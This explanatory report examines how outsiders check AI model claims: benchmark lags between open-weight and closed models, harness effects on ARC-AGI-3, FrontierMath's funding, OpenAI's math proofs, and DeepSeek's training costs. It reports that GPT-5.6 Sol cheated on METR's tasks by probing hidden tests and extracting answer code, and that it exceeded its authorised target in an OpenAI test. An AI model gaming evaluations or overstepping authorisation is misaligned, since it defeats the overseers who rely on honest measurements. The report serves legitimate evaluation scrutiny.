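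Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's figures are less one-sided. The table it published three months later, with the Kimi K2 Thinking results, includes DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1 scored 89.0% on a broad test of knowledge, less than a point below GPT-5. It also beat gpt-oss, the open-weight American model in the comparison, on six of eight tests, losing only on the two hacking tests. Lutnick's summary fits how DeepSeek compares with the best closed American models at hacking and software engineering, but not the whole table.

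CAISI has partial answers to both objections. It says it chose its tests before it knew the results, which would have prevented it from picking only those on which V4 Pro did badly. But the write-up includes no dated record of this choice, and tests chosen in advance can still favour one side, for example by giving a lot of weight to skills in which American models are known to lead. CAISI also published its main settings, the harness and the token budgets, so a critic with enough hardware can rerun the public tests and look for mistakes.

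CAISI has published results that favour Chinese companies, which is better evidence of its good faith. In 2025 it reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's performance at 35% lower cost, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of the seven tests for which it compared costs. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

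The best protection against bias is a second tester. Other researchers can download the same weights and run tests that CAISI didn't design, and several have.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Governments pay attention to how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire says the American lead over China is about seven months and that limits on chip exports to China helped create it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities without the same safeguards.

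UK AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and with long simulated attacks. Models got five attempts at each short task. The main simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well as the open-weight one and counted the months between their releases.

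Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this index to measure the lag as Raschka did, from the first closed model to reach the same score. The table shows how much the measured lag can vary for a single model.

| Model | Measured by | Tasks | Level of performance | Lag in months |
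|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Reasoning | Just below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3–6 |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | Long simulated attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |
| V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
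| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields tested | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

Testers from the two governments used different tasks, but both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. This suggests that much of the disagreement in the table comes from testers measuring different skills. UK AISI's own two figures also differ by about three months. It treats the longer one as weaker evidence because that figure comes from simulated networks, and it has far fewer of those than short tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

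Epoch AI combines many public benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, using a form of item response theory that also lets benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. These averages cover several models and many kinds of task, whereas CAISI's eight-month figure is for one model on tests CAISI selected. Averages can also hide longer lags in particular skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

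That is longer than the four months that CAISI and UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on most of their hacking tests. One possible reason is that closed models improved unusually fast at hacking in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. GLM-5.2 had matched a model from before that jump. UK AISI had warned that its figures didn't predict whether open-weight developers would match the April models as quickly.

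The estimated gap also depends on whether the tests are public. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared two sets of benchmarks with no tests in common, one public and one private. The trend was similar in both, but the public set understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train on public tests or tune their models to do well on them, and the difference could arise if open-weight developers do this more than closed developers. Testers may also have run the open-weight models badly on the private tests.

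The same scores can give different estimates of how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones, depending on how the lag is calculated. New models appear at irregular intervals, so an open-weight model usually scores between two earlier closed ones. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models, which gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models and measuring the gap between the lines gave 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two methods gave 1.2 to 1.6 months and 2.9 months, respectively. Tool use and short programming tasks make up more than half of that index, and scaling01 argues that it measures everyday usefulness better than it measures general ability.

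All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. Open-weight models could take longer than that to catch up with today's best closed models. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, which is about twice the lag measured backwards.

### When the leaderboard model isn't the released one

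Having the weights also lets outsiders check whether a developer's advertised score comes from the model that people can download. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score that put Meta in second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In the announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

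People who downloaded Maverick noticed that it didn't write like the model on the leaderboard, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena confirmed that Meta had submitted a version customised to appeal to human voters, and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also tightened its rules and published a sample of the contests so that people could see what voters had preferred. The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

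The leaderboard score was a real result for a model that Meta hadn't released. The announcement included the word "experimental", but readers couldn't have known from that how much the difference between the two models mattered. Outsiders could find out because they had the released weights for comparison.

### Why the same weights score differently on different hosts

Most users of an open-weight model rent access from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The company decides how to run the weights, and its decisions can change the model's scores.

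Reasoning effort can make the largest difference to a model's score. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro with step-by-step reasoning turned off and at two higher levels. Between no reasoning and the highest level, the model's score rose from 31.7% to 95.2% on problems from a February 2026 mathematics contest, and from 72.9% to 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek gave the model room for 384,000 tokens at the highest level, compared with 8,000 when reasoning was off. A host that sets a lower limit to save money may cut the model off before it reaches an answer.

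Hosts may also round the weights, for example from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. This is called quantization, and it can make a model slightly worse. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that rounding hadn't made the model much worse.

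Prompts also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Some hosts add filters that block certain requests, and others make mistakes when setting up a new model. Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change tiny rounding errors, and so occasionally change a word in the answer. DeepSeek wrote software for V4 to make its calculations come out the same each time.

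When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, instead of using a hosting company. It warned that tests run through APIs from Z.ai, DeepSeek or other companies might give different results, especially on safeguards. If testers without suitable hardware use the developer's API, the developer may see their private questions. According to *How far behind are open models?*, Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, are among those that use other hosts for this reason. Any faults at those hosts would lower the open-weight models' scores and make their lag behind closed models look longer than it is.

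Even CAISI's own published figures vary. In early July 2026, it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to build attacks. Two weeks later, its joint assessment with UK AISI gave the same model 24%. The difference is small compared with Mythos Preview's score of 57%, but it is about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment. A customer choosing between two open-weight models a few points apart would learn more by testing both on the host it plans to use than from published scores.

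## What can outsiders check when a model is available only through its developer?

To test a closed model, outsiders have to send questions to the developer's or a partner's servers and score the answers. They can still learn a lot by writing new questions, asking each one as often as they can afford to, and comparing different companies' models. But they can't keep the model from changing, and they can't see everything that happens between the question and the answer.

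### What a paying customer can't see or control

The developer decides which version of the model answers and what software surrounds it. In 2025, Epoch AI wanted to try three expensive models on its hardest mathematics problems, but none of them had an API yet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that its staff put 48 problems to the models through their web apps and marked the answers by hand. OpenAI then added one of the three, GPT-5 Pro, to its API, and Epoch AI repeated the test with its usual testing software. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. Epoch AI couldn't inspect the app, so it couldn't tell whether the results differed by chance or because the app gave the model different instructions and tools.

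Customers don't see the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's models, for example, write out their reasoning before they reply, but OpenAI shares the raw text only with selected testers. A tester who sees only the answer may not notice that the model guessed it or found a way to avoid doing the task.

Customers also can't switch off the developer's filters. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test OpenAI built to see whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI ran Sol without the safeguards it uses in its products, so a customer couldn't repeat that measurement even with a copy of the test.

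### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The software around the model made an unusually large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many moves it needs compared with those people.

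GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI attributed the low score to the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI wrote its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised the conversation when it grew too long (compaction). With this harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

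OpenAI had an obvious interest in explaining away a bad score, but ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex both keep the reasoning and use compaction. A test without these features therefore measures a setup that most customers don't use. ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to expose models' weaknesses and give every company's model the same conditions.

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for games outside the public set.

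| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's 62.7% score therefore measures how well it plays when it has to manage its own memory. This harness gives every company's model the same interface, so the 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing Astra with a competitor. The Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's 99.9% score measures how well it plays with memory software that OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

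TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the press, including TNW in its own launch coverage, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra got 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in a few months, but it is more than a third below a perfect score.

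In the bottom row of the table, where reasoning was set to "none", Astra scored about 61 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard one. Retained reasoning can't easily explain the gap if there was no reasoning to retain. Compaction may have made the difference, or the state that OpenAI's software saves between moves may contain something else that helps. ARC Prize can't inspect that state, because OpenAI's API passes it along in a form testers can't read.

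With public weights, testers could have read whatever the model had saved, turned retention and compaction on one at a time, and measured the effect of each. They would also have needed OpenAI's compaction software or their own version of it. But they would still have disagreed about which harness to use for the headline score, because the choice depends on whether the reader wants to compare models or predict how a product will perform. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

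### When the model cheats on the test

METR had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than a customer gets and still couldn't produce a firm result. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For a test published in June 2026, METR (2026) received Sol's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, the final version of the model, and a "railfree" version, from which OpenAI had presumably removed some restrictions.

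Sol kept cheating, so the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the hidden tests were checking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

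| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually scores a cheated task as a failure, which may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. When METR left cheated tasks out, it had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

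METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and the highest is far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable. How much a model cheats can also depend on how the tester words the prompts and instructions, so another laboratory might have seen less cheating from the same model.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

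With Sol's weights, other researchers could have varied the instructions to see whether Sol cheated less, and METR's critics could have looked for cheating that METR missed. The weights still wouldn't have given anyone a reliable time horizon, because researchers would have had to decide how to score the cheating and would have needed more long tasks.

### Who owns the questions?

Outside tests are less independent when the developer has paid for them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a reserved set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians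 who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement.

OpenAI said in that announcement that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. Both figures may be accurate. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness and more computing power, the set of problems had grown, and the released model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December. But outsiders never had access to the December model, so they couldn't check the higher figure by repeating the test.

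OpenAI's access to the problems also raised the question of whether it had trained on them. OpenAI had promised not to, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the agreement was only verbal. Epoch AI added, in a statement in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that AI companies benefit from having tests their models haven't seen. That's true of a company's researchers, who need to know whether a new model is better than the last, but its sales staff benefit from a high score regardless of how the model got it.

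Outsiders can look for signs that a developer trained its model on test problems by withholding some of the problems and comparing the model's results on the two sets. In 2025, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on 48 especially hard problems. OpenAI owned and had access to 28 of them, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it owned, the model should have done better on those. The results give no sign that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on them, but eight solved problems are too few to prove that it kept the promise.

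OpenAI got more access to the reserved part of the main set, where Epoch AI planned to give it the questions for 50 problems and withhold only the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objects that testing on these problems can't show how a model does on problems nobody at OpenAI has seen. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. Even fully reserved problems lose some protection once Epoch AI sends them to a closed model.

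Keeping the problems private also means that few people can look for mistakes in them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected set in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI may have marked some correct answers to faulty questions as wrong, so scores from before June 2026 aren't comparable with later ones.

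Epoch AI now publishes its code, its full prompt and its limit of a million tokens per problem. It also publishes 12 of the problems, with records of models' attempts at them. It discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can use this information to judge how Epoch AI runs the test, but they still have to trust it about the 326 problems they can't see.

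If OpenAI had released the weights of the o3 it tested in December 2024, Epoch AI could have found out how much of the drop from 25% to 10% came from the model and how much from the harness. It could also have run the reserved problems on its own machines without OpenAI seeing them. Other researchers would still not have had the problems, because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the ones OpenAI owns. They would also have had to search the training data to find out whether OpenAI had trained on the problems.

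### Proofs from a model that nobody outside can use

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it hadn't released. Outsiders couldn't query the model, but they can check some of its results more thoroughly than a benchmark score, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

For many of the results, OpenAI added a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI also uses Lean in its own test of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the check, which starts with a statement of the problem in Lean that the tester trusts. A program called Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes Lean's own checker. The tester has to trust the checking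 software and whoever translated the problem into Lean, but not the model or the company behind it.

All 68 of these problems were unsolved when Epoch AI compiled the list in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them because a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. This is good outside evidence that at least some of the manuscripts contain important mathematics.

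At the end of November, however, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42% of the release's main results had a Lean version. Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

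For the rest, mathematicians have to read the manuscripts, which they have already found difficult. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes one who looked up the solution to a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

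Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean version didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may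 have produced two different proofs.

Outsiders also can't use Lean to check how OpenAI got its results. OpenAI says it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to disclose both. Sutherland says people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to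 solve.

Outsiders who see only a model's successes can greatly underestimate what those successes cost, as an experiment by Epoch AI shows. Epoch AI gave a pre-release version of Astra one attempt at each of the 68 Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Astra solved two. Epoch AI then made many more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

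In August, OpenAI released ten proofs and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October figure of 4,000 attempted problems is an improvement, and it implies that about one problem in eleven led to a published group of results. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI's count, and they don't know how many times the model tried each problem.

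Human help is just as hard to check. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions two exceptions to the usual procedure that OpenAI disclosed. In one, people edited the write-up of a result on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read. The Navier–Stokes result led to a serious dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A computer can confirm that the proof is valid, but not whether the allegations are true.

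With the weights and the prompts, mathematicians could give the model the same 4,000 problems and measure how often it succeeds and at what cost. They could also be sure that it hadn't learned the answers since October. If OpenAI offers the model only as a service, it may offer a later version trained on the published proofs, and solving the problems again would then prove little. Even a successful replication wouldn't show whether people had helped with the original runs, so outsiders would need OpenAI's own records to check that.

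OpenAI has sometimes withheld even the proof. On 26 October 2026, it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound enough to "exist". Proving this is part of another famous open problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Meanwhile, other mathematicians couldn't read the proof or test the model.

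## Can anyone check how a model was trained and what it cost?

A model's weights contain almost no record of how the developer produced them. Two companies could spend very different sums, on different chips and data, and end up with similar models. To verify a claim about training, outsiders usually have to start from the developer's own figures and check whether they are consistent with each other.

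### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known claim about training costs comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the open-weight model DeepSeek later used to build R1. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, people in the field believed that rival models had cost tens of millions of dollars. The US stock market fell sharply when R1 came out in January 2025.

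The $5.576 million covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek wrote that it had left out earlier research and trial runs, such as the two smaller models it trained to test whether 8-bit arithmetic was precise enough. V3 also learned from the outputs of a model in the R1 series, but the cost table doesn't list the cost of training that model. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the assumed rental price doesn't show what the company paid for hardware or staff.

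Outsiders can test whether the GPU-hours are plausible. A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from three rounds of matrix multiplication. One produces the model's prediction and two work out how to adjust the model, and each round needs one multiplication and one addition per weight.

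V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The true number is somewhat higher because the rule leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with the ones before it.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns from raw text. That is about 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip must have averaged about 343 trillion useful operations per second. An H800's theoretical peak is roughly 990 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation in 8-bit and kept some parts at higher precision.

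Chips always run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data. V3's design adds to the wait because it spreads the model over many chips that have to exchange results. DeepSeek wrote that the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating if its engineers hadn't found a way to do both at once.

Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, another open-weight model, also make DeepSeek's claim look ordinary. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Llama needed 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, for similar or worse performance. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each of Meta's chips. DeepSeek saved most of its computing by designing a model that uses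 less computation per token, and anyone can confirm that design from the published weights.

Calculating the speed per chip can rule out impossible figures, but it can't confirm DeepSeek's. For 14.8 trillion tokens, only a claim of fewer than about 460,000 GPU-hours would have been physically impossible. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours, the speed per chip would have been the same. Another laboratory could build a model of the same design and time a short stretch of training to find out whether DeepSeek could have trained V3 at the stated cost. Confirming that it did would require DeepSeek's logs and invoices.

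The weights don't reveal which chips the developer used either. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023, so a company that had obtained banned chips would have a reason to hide them.

### What peer review of R1 added

In September 2025, *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues' peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Scientific American describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. The paper's supplement disclosed what DeepSeek spent turning V3's base model into R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own version of the paper, reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train an experimental model called R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and that preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The table combines these figures with those for V3, at $2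 per GPU-hour throughout.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | About 101,000 | About $202,000 |
| R1: preparing data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | About 41,000 | About $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to the $294,000 that DeepSeek gave as R1's cost. The subheading of a Scientific American article says DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, but the article itself explains that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model, which anyone starting from scratch would also have to pay for.

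The reviewers also got DeepSeek to say more about its data. R1's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions and gets rewards for good answers, used 26,000 mathematics, 17,000 programming contest, 22,000 science and 15,000 logic questions, along with 66,000 general prompts. A separate training stage used about 800,000 worked examples. DeepSeek released samples of these and described how it had made the rest. It didn't publish the base model's pre-training data.

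Guo and colleagues added a safety report with results from public and in-house tests. They rated R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when combined with DeepSeek's "risk control system". They also acknowledged that attackers could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its protections.

Peer reviewers read a paper and question its authors, but they don't normally audit a company's records. R1's reviewers could press DeepSeek to explain its method, and other laboratories could then try it themselves. The reviewers had no comparable way to confirm the GPU-hours or find out what was in the pre-training data. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that without this kind of publication it becomes very hard to judge whether AI systems pose risks. *Why Did I Criticize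 That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, argues that the review didn't go far enough and calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

### Did Chinese developers train on American models' answers?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do it openly with their own models; DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller ones. It becomes contentious when a company uses a competitor's model, because the competitor has paid for much of the work. A low training cost would then be misleading, since it would leave out the competitor's spending.

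In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3's base model might therefore have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also wrote that it hadn't intentionally added synthetic data from OpenAI during the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training, but that statement doesn't cover the earlier phases.

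The way R1-Zero learned helps explain why both the denial and the acknowledgement could be true. For each question, DeepSeek had the model produce 16 answers and scored each one for accuracy, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then compared each score r with the average of all 16:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If one answer out of 16 is right, it gets an A of about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from accuracy.

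The method therefore depends on a base model that already gets hard questions right sometimes. On a 2024 mathematics contest, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of this training to 77.9%. That increase didn't require showing the model OpenAI's reasoning. But Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that the base model may have guessed well partly because its web data included other companies' outputs.

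Tunstall said he couldn't be 100% sure that DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it worked well enough without them. Those attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy OpenAI's reasoning, which makes the accusation less plausible, but they can't establish what DeepSeek did.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, similarly accused the company of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train it. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls.

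The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes a circumstantial argument for the first accusation. K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on software, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect plenty of programming and general knowledge but little about attacks. Its model might then have the same strengths and weaknesses as K3.

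Another possible explanation for the pattern is that Moonshot put more effort into everyday programming than into hacking. K3 also trailed on Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems, which a filter against hacking requests wouldn't cause. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did even worse on ExploitBench, so weakness at hacking isn't unique to the model Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling. The Decoder's argument shows that K3's results are compatible with distillation, but they are nearly as compatible with ordinary training choices.

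Having K3's weights doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained it on answers collected from Claude. An outsider could look for answers that closely match Claude's, but K3 could have learned these from web pages where people had posted Claude's answers. The best evidence is in the two companies' private records. Anthropic can see which accounts requested large numbers of answers, and Moonshot knows what it trained on. Even if Anthropic proved that Moonshot had collected millions of answers, it would still have to show that Moonshot used them to train K3 and not, for example, to test it. A third party would probably need both companies' records to decide.

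### Guessing at closed models

Outsiders have even less information when a developer also withholds the weights. Only two of the thirteen companies in the transparency index disclosed how much computing power their final training run used, so researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere have to estimate it. If they can find or infer a model's size and the amount of training data, they can use the 6 × N × D rule. Otherwise they can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak that the developer probably achieved. When they know too little for either method, they can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training computing power is known.

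V3 shows that the chip method can work well with good information. If DeepSeek had disclosed only that it used 2,048 H800s for just under two months, an outsider who guessed that the chips ran at 20% to 50% of their 16-bit peak would have estimated between 2.1 × 10^24 and 5.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's full figures imply 3.3 × 10^24, well inside that range.

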